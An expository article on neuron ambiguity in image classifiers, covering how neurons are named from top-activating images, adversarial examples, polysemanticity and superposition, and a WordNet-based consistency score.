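# Neuron ambiguity in image classifiers: whether a single neuron responds to one concept, how this is measured, and whether training can improve it

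## How a neuron in an image classifier gets its name

A neuron, or single unit, in a neural network is ambiguous if it responds strongly to several unrelated things. Neuron ambiguity is studied mostly in image classifiers, programs that take a picture and output a label for it, because researchers there often name neurons. If the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly all show the heads of birds, researchers call it the "bird head" neuron. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such a neuron's name still fits when the inputs are not the ordinary photographs used to choose that name.

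### What a classifier computes

Most named neurons are in convolutional networks. These networks take an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and pass it through a series of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard layer, which slides a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, across its input. At each position the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large where the local pattern resembles the filter. The layer then replaces every negative result with zero (the "relu" function, $\max(x, 0)$). Some layers add a pooling step, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

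The output of one layer is the input of the next. The last few layers are fully connected, so every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and position no longer matters. At the end, a function called softmax turns the last layer's outputs into probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1.

Training sets the weights in the filters; nobody writes them by hand. A loss function compares the network's probabilities with the true label of each image, and the loss is high when the true class gets a low probability. The training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Zeiler and Fergus went through 1.3 million labelled images 70 times, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. After training, the filters respond to whatever patterns helped to tell the classes apart, and people have to investigate to find out what those patterns are.

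Each filter in a convolutional layer produces its own grid of responses, called a channel or feature map, and "neuron" usually means the whole channel. Its activation at one position is a single number. To get one number for a whole image, researchers usually take the maximum or the mean over all positions. Some older papers instead count each position of each channel as a separate neuron. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives its network 500,000 neurons, a figure that makes sense only under this way of counting. The network's fifth layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 positions, which makes 43,264 neurons in the older sense but 256 for the purpose of naming.

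### ImageNet and three standard networks

Most of these networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. It is organized according to WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with whippets under dogs and dogs under animals. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports over 76,000 citations of the original ImageNet paper.

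"ImageNet" usually means the smaller dataset used in an annual competition, though. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this dataset, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. No class is a subcategory of another. Each image has one label, even if it shows several objects. The classes are an uneven sample of the visible world, since 120 of them are dog breeds.

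Three families of network come up repeatedly. AlexNet, by Krizhevsky and colleagues, has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters. Its error rate in the 2012 competition was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. VGG-16 comes from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), which used very small 3-by-3 filters in networks of 16 to 19 layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced ResNet, in which shortcut connections add a block's input $x$ to its output, $y = F(x) + x$, so the block only has to compute the difference between $y$ and $x$. Dong and colleagues worked with AlexNet, VGG-16 and an 18-layer ResNet.

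### From top-activating images to a name

To name a neuron, researchers usually start by running a set of images through the network and recording the neuron's activation on each. The images with the highest activations are the neuron's top-activating images. Researchers choose how many of these to examine. Zeiler and Fergus showed nine, while Dong and colleagues took the top 1% of the ImageNet validation set, or 500 images.

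Looking at whole photographs can be misleading, so a second step marks the region of each image responsible for the activation. Zeiler and Fergus give an example from the fifth layer of their network, where the top patches for one channel seem to have little in common. When they traced the activation back to the pixels behind it, they found that the channel responded to the grass in the background, not to the objects in front.

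The marking method that Dong and colleagues use comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. Zhou and colleagues collected 200,000 images, about half of them scenes and half objects, and picked the ones that activated a given neuron most strongly. They made about 5,000 copies of each picked image and hid a different spot in each copy under an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels, moving the patch three pixels at a time. Then they ran the copies through the network. If hiding a spot changes the neuron's activation a lot, the neuron depends on that spot. A discrepancy map shows the size of the change at each spot in the image.

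Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of an image a neuron depends on. They centred the maps of many images on the point of strongest response and averaged them. In the last pooling layer of a network with AlexNet's design, a neuron's connections cover a region 195 pixels wide, but the measured region was about 72 pixels wide.

The last step is to name the neuron. Zhou and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to do this. A worker saw the 60 top images for a neuron, each cropped to the region that excited it, and typed in what they had in common, with no list of terms to choose from. The worker also marked the images that did not fit and sorted the concept into one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers planted three images that did not excite the neuron.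 The neuron's precision is the share of the 60 images that fitted the name. In each layer, around 60% of neurons had a precision above 75%. Dong and colleagues also looked over top images, and named neuron 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 "bird head".

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Zhou and colleagues used the procedure to compare two networks of the same design. One had learned the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. The other, Places-CNN, had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, without being told which objects they contained. Many neurons in its late layers still had top images that showed one kind of object, and there were more of these neurons than in the ImageNet network. In the last pooling layer of Places-CNN, fifteen neurons had buildings as their theme, nine had people, and six had lamps, each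 a different type of lamp. In the ImageNet network, fifteen neurons had dogs as their theme.

To find out why neurons responded to these objects and not others, Zhou and colleagues counted how often each object appears in a separate set of 8,220 fully annotated scenes, and how often each is the most useful clue to the kind of scene. The number of neurons per object correlated at 0.54 with frequency and at 0.84 with usefulness. This fits the view that training produces more neurons for objects that help with the task. It also makes it less likely that the names merely reflect how the workers who supplied them happened to see the images, because the workers didn't know these statistics.

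Of the 256 neurons in that layer, 115 did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues say they cannot rule out that textures or object parts account for some of the responses. The phrase "object detector" remained in use anyway. Later methods such as Network Dissection automated the naming by comparing a neuron's response with images in which every pixel has a concept label.

### What a name leaves open

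A name based on a neuron's top-activating images describes what was present in the images from one dataset that activated the neuron most. The precision metric used by Zhou and colleagues estimates how likely the concept is to be present when the activation is extreme. It doesn't measure how often the neuron fires less strongly for something else, or how often it stays inactive when the concept is clearly visible.

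Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested neurons in AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They recorded activations on all 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had labelled correctly, and used the class labels instead of names chosen by people. Of the 60 images that most strongly activate neuron 1199 in the first fully connected layer, 59 show Monarch butterflies, a precision of .98. But the set contains 1,241 Monarchs, so most of them fall outside the top 60, and for 72 of them the neuron's activation is exactly zero. AlexNet labelled those 72 correctly too, so other neurons must have produced the correct label.

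Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but also many more images of other things. At the level that best separates Monarchs from the rest, over 99% of the images above it are not Monarchs. This is partly because Monarchs are rare in the set. Even if a neuron stayed below the threshold for nine in ten of the other images, about 72,000 would still exceed it, nearly sixty for each Monarch. The 72 zeros are harder to explain this way. Still, neuron 1199 can be a poor butterfly detector without being ambiguous. Gale and colleagues think it responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes, and a neuron that responded reliably to one particular wing pattern could produce similar numbers.

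Before Zhou and colleagues published, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had raised a more basic doubt in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The top images for neuron $i$ are the images $x$ that maximise $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in a layer and $e_i$ selects the $i$-th entry. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, in effect a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer, and the top images for $v$ seemed to share a theme just as often. They judged this by looking at rows of pictures, for handwritten digits and for AlexNet, rather than by counting. If they are right, a common theme among a neuron's top images is weak evidence that the neuron stands for something. They add that this kind of analysis "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain", meaning all the inputs that are not in the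 dataset.

### Adversarial images

The same paper supplied a way to explore that domain. An adversarial image is an image with a slight change, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier mislabel it. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. Szegedy and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a target label $l$, find the smallest change $r$ such that

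$$f(x + r) = l \quad \text{and every pixel of } x + r \text{ stays between 0 and 1.}$$

Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimise the sum $c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x + r, l)$. The first term grows with the size of the change $r$, and the second is small when the classifier assigns the target label $l$. They adjust the constant $c$, which sets the balance between the two terms, until the label changes. Dong and colleagues minimise a similar sum of the distance from the original image and the loss on the target class.

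Szegedy and colleagues found small changes that made the classifier mislabel every image they tried. In one set of altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich", the pixels differed from the originals by an average of 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale. The effect depends on the direction of the change. When random noise made handwritten digits hard to read, the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly, but directed changes about sixteen times weaker reduced its accuracy to zero.

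Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper method, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$ with true label $y$. The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x J$ at each pixel shows whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss, and the gradient's size shows how fast. FGSM uses only the sign, so it changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. In the best-known example, a change of $\epsilon = .007$ makes GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, label a panda as a "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted version, which replaces $y$ with the target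 label $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss on $t$.

FGSM buys its speed with a rough assumption, that the loss keeps changing at the same rate over the whole step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its designers meant it to be fast and never claimed that it finds the smallest change. Taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient after each does better. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this iterated form as projected gradient descent, or PGD:

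$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The superscript $t$ now counts steps, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel. If a step takes the total change outside that set, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest allowed one.

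PGD can start from a random point near the original image. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 such points for each of several small images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attack relying only on gradients is unlikely to do much better. They then used PGD to produce the images for adversarial training, in which a network learns to label altered images correctly.

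All of these attacks are designed to change the final label, not the response of any particular neuron in the middle of the network. Researchers therefore have to measure separately how the bird-head neuron responds when the network mislabels a photograph of something else as "bird".

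## What it means for a neuron to respond to several unrelated concepts

In a 2019 paper, Dong and colleagues call a neuron ambiguous if it fires for "various unrelated concepts". Their example is a neuron that detects parrots. Among real photographs, it fires for parrots, but it also fires for some unusual inputs, such as adversarial images, that show something quite different. They call these inputs singular points. A neuron is consistent if its singular points are hard to find.

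How hard singular points are to find depends on which images are searched. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high consists of 150,528 numbers, so nobody can check every possible image. Any claim that a neuron is consistent therefore has to specify which inputs it covers. Dong and colleagues measure consistency separately on ordinary and adversarial images. Their definition of a singular point includes only false alarms, in which a neuron responds to an image that lacks its concept. If a small change to a photograph of a parrot switched the parrot neuron off, the altered photograph would not be a singular point.

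### Mixture and instability

This definition combines two different faults. A mixed neuron fires for several unrelated things in ordinary photographs. An unstable neuron might barely respond to a photograph of a teapot but fire strongly for a copy with changes too small for a person to see. Any large collection of photographs will contain singular points for a mixed neuron, but if the neuron is only unstable, someone has to construct them.

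The parrot neuron is unstable but not mixed, since among real images it fires only for parrots. A neuron can also be mixed but stable. Suppose one neuron detects cat faces with activation $a$, another detects car fronts with activation $b$, and a small change to an image shifts either activation by at most $\delta$. A third neuron that outputs $\max(a, b)$ is mixed, because it fires for both cats and cars. Its activation also shifts by at most $\delta$, so it is as stable as the two clean detectors.

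In real networks, too, one of the two faults can improve without the other. Dong and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet to respond more stably and compared it with a normal one, using a consistency score that is high when the classes that excite a neuron are few or closely related. On adversarial images, the average score was 0.0206 after the special training, against 0.0133 for the normal network. The training did not reduce mixture in ordinary images, where the score was slightly lower, at 0.0251 against 0.0261.

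### Polysemantic and multifaceted neurons

Most researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe one in *Zoom In* (2020): neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Neuron 4e:55 appears to respond to cats and cars separately, not to some subtle property they share. Olah and colleagues checked this with feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation. The resulting images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. This is better evidence than top-activating photographs, which can also contain things that merely accompany whatever activates the neuron. In feature visualization, things appear in the final image because they raise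 the activation, although a person still has to judge what the image shows.

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to trace how a network works. Olah and colleagues try to explain each neuron through its connections to neurons in the previous layer. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, that one connection stands for 25 possible relationships that nobody can examine separately.

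However, a neuron can have varied top images without being polysemantic. *Zoom In* also describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects dog heads facing either way. Over three layers, the network has one set of neurons for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. The dog-head neuron comes later and responds to both. Its top images fall into two groups, but both show dog heads. Such neurons are called "multifaceted", a term that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. In 2021, Goh and colleagues described a similar case, multimodal neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of one subject.

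*Zoom In* defines a multifaceted neuron in its glossary as one that responds to several different cases, and a polysemantic neuron as a multifaceted neuron whose cases are unrelated. Whether a multifaceted neuron is polysemantic therefore depends on what counts as "unrelated".

### How different is "unrelated"?

Whether a neuron counts as ambiguous depends on how finely concepts are divided. A neuron that fires for cats and dogs is ambiguous about species but consistent about the class of animal, since both are mammals. A neuron that fires for every dog is ambiguous between the 120 dog breeds among ImageNet's classes. Neuron 4e:55 has three meanings if cat faces and cat legs are separate concepts, and two if both count as "cat".

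Dong and colleagues deal with this by measuring how far apart two classes are in WordNet, the hierarchy behind ImageNet. In their illustration, a tabby cat and a kitty cat are two steps apart, while a Persian cat and a wolfhound are four steps apart. A parameter in the consistency score sets how quickly relatedness falls with distance. The parameter makes the scale explicit, but someone still has to choose its value, and a different choice could change which of two neurons gets the higher consistency score.

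WordNet groups things by what they are, but a neuron in an image classifier may group them by how they look. A lemon and a tennis ball are far apart in WordNet's hierarchy, but a detector of small yellow round things should fire for both. Zeiler and Fergus's channel seemed to respond to unrelated objects until they noticed the grass behind the objects. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Dreyer and colleagues, in which neuron 1929 in the second-to-last layer of a 50-layer ResNet fires strongly for lipstick and for wild boars. It is hard to think of a feature these share, but that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

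Something similar happens in language models, where it is easier to test. A neuron that fires for text about lenders and text about riversides looks polysemantic, but it may only be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared pairs of texts that share a word but not its meaning with pairs that share a meaning but not the word. In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations consistently overlapped more when the texts shared the word. Some of what standard measures count as a mixture of two concepts is therefore a response to one property that researchers had not considered.

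A broader name can describe a mixed neuron as responding to a single concept, but only if the neuron also responds to the other things that name covers. If the cat-and-dog neuron is really a mammal neuron, it should fire for horses and whales too. If it doesn't, "cat or dog" is a less tidy but more accurate description than "mammal".

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three ways to say what counts as one feature, meaning one property of the input that a network represents:

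- Any function of the input could count. But then "cat or car" is a feature like any other, and no neuron is ever polysemantic.
- A feature could be a concept that people understand. This rules out useful properties that nobody has thought of yet.
- A feature could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

They prefer the third definition, though they admit it is slightly circular. It makes the problem of scale an empirical question. Cats and dogs are two features if large enough networks give each its own neuron, regardless of how WordNet classifies them. The answer may depend on the training task, since a network trained to distinguish 120 dog breeds needs finer distinctions than one trained only to detect animals.

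### Superposition: more features than neurons

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is that networks have more features to store than neurons to store them in. The outputs of a layer of $m$ neurons form a point in $m$-dimensional space, and each feature can have its own direction in that space. At most $m$ directions can be at right angles to each other, but if the angles can be a few degrees off, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $m$. Elhage and colleagues use the term "superposition" for storing more features than there are dimensions.

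Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with three features in two dimensions. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. To make this concrete, let the features be a cat face, a car front and a dog snout, with the directions

$$w_{\text{cat}} = (0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_{\text{car}} = (0.5,\ -0.87), \qquad w_{\text{dog}} = (-1,\ 0).$$

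The first number in each pair is the activation of neuron 1 and the second is that of neuron 2. In this small model, activations can be negative. If an image contains several features, the activations are the sum of those features' directions. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

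| Image contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Dog reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog snout | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat face and car front | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has an activation of 0.5 for a cat face and 0.5 for a car front, so anyone who studies only that neuron will find it polysemantic. This loses no information as long as features appear one at a time, because neuron 2 distinguishes the cat from the car. When a cat and a car appear together, the reading for each drops to half. When all three features appear, the activations cancel out, as if the image were empty, so no method could recover the features from them.

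Whether sharing a neuron is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for two features that share a single neuron, one stored as $+1$ and the other as $-1$. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, the network makes an error only when both are present, and the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of $p$. If each feature appears in 1% of images, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

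Small trained networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

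Elhage and colleagues say that it's "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Zoom In* provides some evidence from a real classifier. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the connections instead spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, so an inability to tell them apart can't explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues think this saves neurons for more important tasks, and it should do little harm if cars and dogs seldom appear at the same place in a photograph. However, this single circuit doesn't show how many polysemantic neurons arise in the same way.

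### Mixed neurons without a shortage

A neuron can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues give a simple example with two features and two neurons. At first each feature has its own neuron. If both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back gives each feature its own neuron again, so the neurons are polysemantic without superposition.

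*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) describes how training can produce neurons that respond to several unrelated features, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity. Before training, the weights are random, so some neuron happens to respond to a given feature slightly more than the others do. Training amplifies this difference. If there is also pressure to keep most activations at zero, such as a penalty on their size, that neuron becomes the only one that represents the feature. If the same neuron happens to start with the strongest response to both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

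One can estimate how often this happens. With $m$ neurons, two features have the same leading neuron with probability $1/m$. With $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which gives about $n^2/2m$ collisions. In half of these, both features push the neuron in the same direction. They interfere with each other, and the weaker one loses its place on the neuron. In the other half they push in opposite directions, so the next layer can tell them apart by their sign and training has no reason to separate them. This leaves about

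$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features the estimate is 64 with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096 neurons. Lecomte and colleagues trained small networks across this range, and the counts roughly followed the formula.

Their networks saw only one feature at a time during training, which makes collisions most likely to survive. If dogs and aeroplanes often appeared together, a neuron shared between them would cause errors, and training would tend to separate them. Most pairs of unrelated things rarely appear in the same photograph, so the assumption is plausible. How polysemanticity can be removed depends on its cause. If it comes from a shortage of neurons, removing it means either adding neurons or giving up features, but if it comes from accidents at the start of training, a different starting point or penalty might remove it without reducing the network's accuracy. We cannot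 tell which cause was at work by looking at a neuron's responses.

### Are single neurons special?

Szegedy and colleagues' comparison suggested that random mixtures of neurons are as meaningful as single neurons. If so, there is no reason to take the neuron as the basic unit of analysis, or to expect it to have only one meaning, as the word "polysemantic" suggests it should.

In some layers, a neuron is an arbitrary direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a layer's output passes to the next layer without further processing, one can rotate all its directions and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. The network behaves exactly as before, but every neuron now represents something different.

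Convolutional layers are different because they apply ReLU to each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons before setting negative values to zero gives a different result from rotating them afterward, so the equivalence no longer holds. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which means that its structure encourages features to line up with neurons during training. This may not happen for every feature, since superposition has the opposite effect.

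The most detailed evidence that some neurons correspond to features concerns neurons for curves in an early layer of InceptionV1. Besides looking at the images that most excited each neuron, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves at many angles and found that each neuron fired only near its own angle. When they rotated a photograph that excited one curve neuron, its activation faded and the neuron for the next angle took over. They also worked out from the weights how earlier line detectors combine into a curve detector, then set the weights of a new detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. A random mixture of neurons would be unlikely to pass all these tests. Olah and colleagues concede that some rare other input might excite the curve neurons. The tests show that meaningful neurons exist, but not how common they are, because the neurons were chosen for seeming to respond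 to one feature.

### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied whole populations of neurons instead of chosen examples. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which respond alike in independently trained models. If two such models both develop a neuron with the same pattern of responses, the pattern probably reflects something in the images rather than an accident of one training run.

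These models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. Some layers exchange information between patches, and others, called MLP layers, process each patch separately. A neuron here is one unit in the middle of an MLP layer. Like a channel in a convolutional network, it has an activation at every position in the image.

In each comparison, Dravid and colleagues paired a model that generates images with one that recognizes them. The recognition models came from three families with different training methods: OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, DINOv2 and Pixio. The matching took four steps:

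1. Generate 50,000 images, spread evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and record the activations of every neuron in both models.
2. Resize the activation maps to a common grid, so that each position in one model corresponds to a position in the other.
3. For each neuron $u$ in one model and each neuron $v$ in the other, calculate the correlation of their activations over all images and positions.
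4. Keep a pair only if $v$ is the closest match to $u$ in its model and $u$ is also the closest match to $v$.

The number of matched neurons $|\mathcal{R}|$ grew with the total number of neurons $x$ as a power law, $|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}$, with an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. Because the exponent is below 1, larger models have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched fraction is about 40% as large. The vision models had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. The exponents were in the same range for language models of up to 30 billion parameters.

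A larger model has more neurons that could match by chance, so Dravid and colleagues ran two checks. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number didn't grow systematically with model size. When they shuffled the positions in one model's activations, so that the two models were no longer responding to the same thing, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. These checks rule out chance as an explanation for the trend, but they don't resolve the doubt about random directions, because neither involves rotating a trained layer and matching the rotated neurons.

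To explain the exponent, Dravid and colleagues treat neurons as a limited resource. Let features have ranks $r = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$, so a few matter a lot and most matter little. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly one neuron represents feature $r$, compared with everything else mixed into that neuron. The network then solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

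where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, making an already clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. In the best solution, features up to some rank get clean neurons and the rest stay mixed. That rank grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, which is slower than $N$. The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The model assumes from the start that features always outnumber neurons, so its agreement with the data is no independent evidence for superposition.

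It also predicts that as models grow, the shared neurons should come closer to responding to one concept each, while the others should keep responding to several. Dravid and colleagues tested this in OpenCLIP models of increasing size, the largest with 4.4 billion parameters. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether each neuron was monosemantic, meaning that it responded to a single coherent visual feature, based on the 20 images that activated the neuron most and maps of where in each image it fired. At each model size, GPT-5.4 judged five groups of 100 shared neurons and five matching groups of other neurons. The fraction judged monosemantic rose with size among the shared neurons and fell among the others.

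This suggests that scale does not make neurons less ambiguous overall. The clean neurons become cleaner and more numerous, but they are a shrinking minority, and the rest become more mixed. Dravid and colleagues advise reading the results as relative trends between populations, since the judge is only a proxy for monosemanticity. The test also misses the same problems as naming neurons by hand, so a neuron that passes could still be as unstable as the parrot neuron.

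Dravid and colleagues tested one language-model neuron on more than its top examples. They used the activation of a shared neuron that fires for JavaScript code, with no other information, to identify JavaScript functions in a labelled collection covering several programming languages. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed functions and false alarms, was 0.98 out of 1. A neuron outside the shared group that also fired for JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection, and its top examples included other web-programming code.

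## Scoring a neuron by the classes that excite it

To score the JavaScript neuron, Dravid and colleagues needed a collection of code in which every function was already labeled. ImageNet's photographs are also labeled, and Dong and colleagues use these labels to calculate their consistency score, which is high if the images that activate a neuron come from few or closely related classes.

### From a neuron's images to one number

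The score builds on a simpler quantity, for one neuron $n$ and one concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{consis}(n, c) = \Pr(x \text{ contains } c \mid x \text{ activates } n)$$

A neuron's consistency with a concept is the probability that an image contains the concept, given that the image activates the neuron. If 100 images activate a neuron and 90 of them show parrots, its consistency with "parrot" is 0.9.

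Calculating this requires deciding which images to use, how strong a response counts as activation, and when an image contains a concept. In 2017, Dong and colleagues treated a neuron as activated by the 500 images it responded to most strongly, the top 1% of the ImageNet validation set. They used each image's class label as its concept, so an image counts as containing exactly one concept, whatever else it shows. The result is a list $p$ of 1,000 shares, one per class, that add up to 1.

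The 2019 paper defines the probability over the space of all images, but its ImageNet scores also come from the validation set. It doesn't give the activation threshold, so nobody can reproduce its scores exactly. A lower threshold lets in weaker responses, which usually come from more classes.

Entropy is the usual way to turn the list into one number. It is low if a few classes account for most of the images and high if many classes have similar shares. Dong and colleagues rejected entropy because it treats every pair of classes as equally different. In their example, a neuron that fires for various dogs, perhaps because of their faces, should score higher than one that fires for cats and dogs, perhaps because of their fur. Entropy is the same for both neurons if they fire for the same number of classes in the same shares.

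The consistency score therefore includes the similarity between each pair of classes:

$$a_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between classes $i$ and $j$ in the WordNet tree, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The 2017 paper uses $\sigma = 1$, and the 2019 paper doesn't give a value. With $\sigma = 1$, a class has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.135 to a class two steps away and 0.0003 to a class four steps away. If $A$ is the table of all these similarities, the score is

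$$\mathrm{consis}(n) = p^{T} A\, p = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, a_{ij}\, p_j$$

The score is the average similarity between the classes of two images drawn at random, with replacement, from those that activate the neuron.

Suppose a neuron's activating images come from twenty classes in equal shares of 0.05. The chance of picking the same class twice is $20 \times 0.05^2 = 0.05$. If the classes are unrelated, with similarities close to zero, the score is about 0.05. If every pair of classes is two steps apart, the remaining 95% of pairs of picks contribute 0.135 each, which raises the score to about 0.18. The table compares this with other cases and with a larger $\sigma$.

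| Classes among the activating images, in equal shares | Score with $\sigma = 1$ | Score with $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 1 | 1 |
| Two classes, four steps apart | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Three unrelated classes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Twenty classes, all two steps apart | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 120 classes, all two steps apart | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Twenty unrelated classes | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With $\sigma = 1$, relatedness has little effect. No ImageNet class is a subcategory of another, so two different classes are at least two steps apart (up to a shared parent and down again), and their similarity is at most 0.135. A neuron that fires equally for all 120 dog breeds would therefore score at most 0.14. A neuron that fires for butterflies, teapots and school buses, one class of each, would score 0.33, although it is a clear case of ambiguity and the dog neuron is not. With $\sigma = 2$, the dog neuron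 would score higher.

The dog neuron would probably score even worse in practice, because not all breeds share a parent. If the tree has one branch for hounds and another for terriers, a hound and a terrier can be four steps apart, like the Persian cat and the wolfhound in Dong and colleagues' illustration. With $\sigma = 1$, they would count as almost as different as a dog and a teapot.

### An effective number of classes

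Without the terms for pairs of different classes, the score is the sum of the squared shares, $\sum_i p_i^2$. Its inverse is the number of unrelated classes with equal shares that would give the same score. For example, twenty unrelated classes with equal shares score 0.05, and $1/0.05 = 20$. If the shares are uneven, the inverse is smaller than the number of classes, because rare classes contribute little.

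Ecologists use the same quantity to measure how many species a community effectively has. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) gives its name, the inverse Simpson concentration, and describes it as the expected number of tries needed to draw two individuals of the same kind. There is also a version for species that resemble each other. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) derives it by replacing the assumption that all states are unrelated with a table of similarities $S$. For the variant that corresponds to squared shares, the result is

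$$\frac{1}{p^{T} S\, p},$$

which is the inverse of the consistency score when $S = A$.

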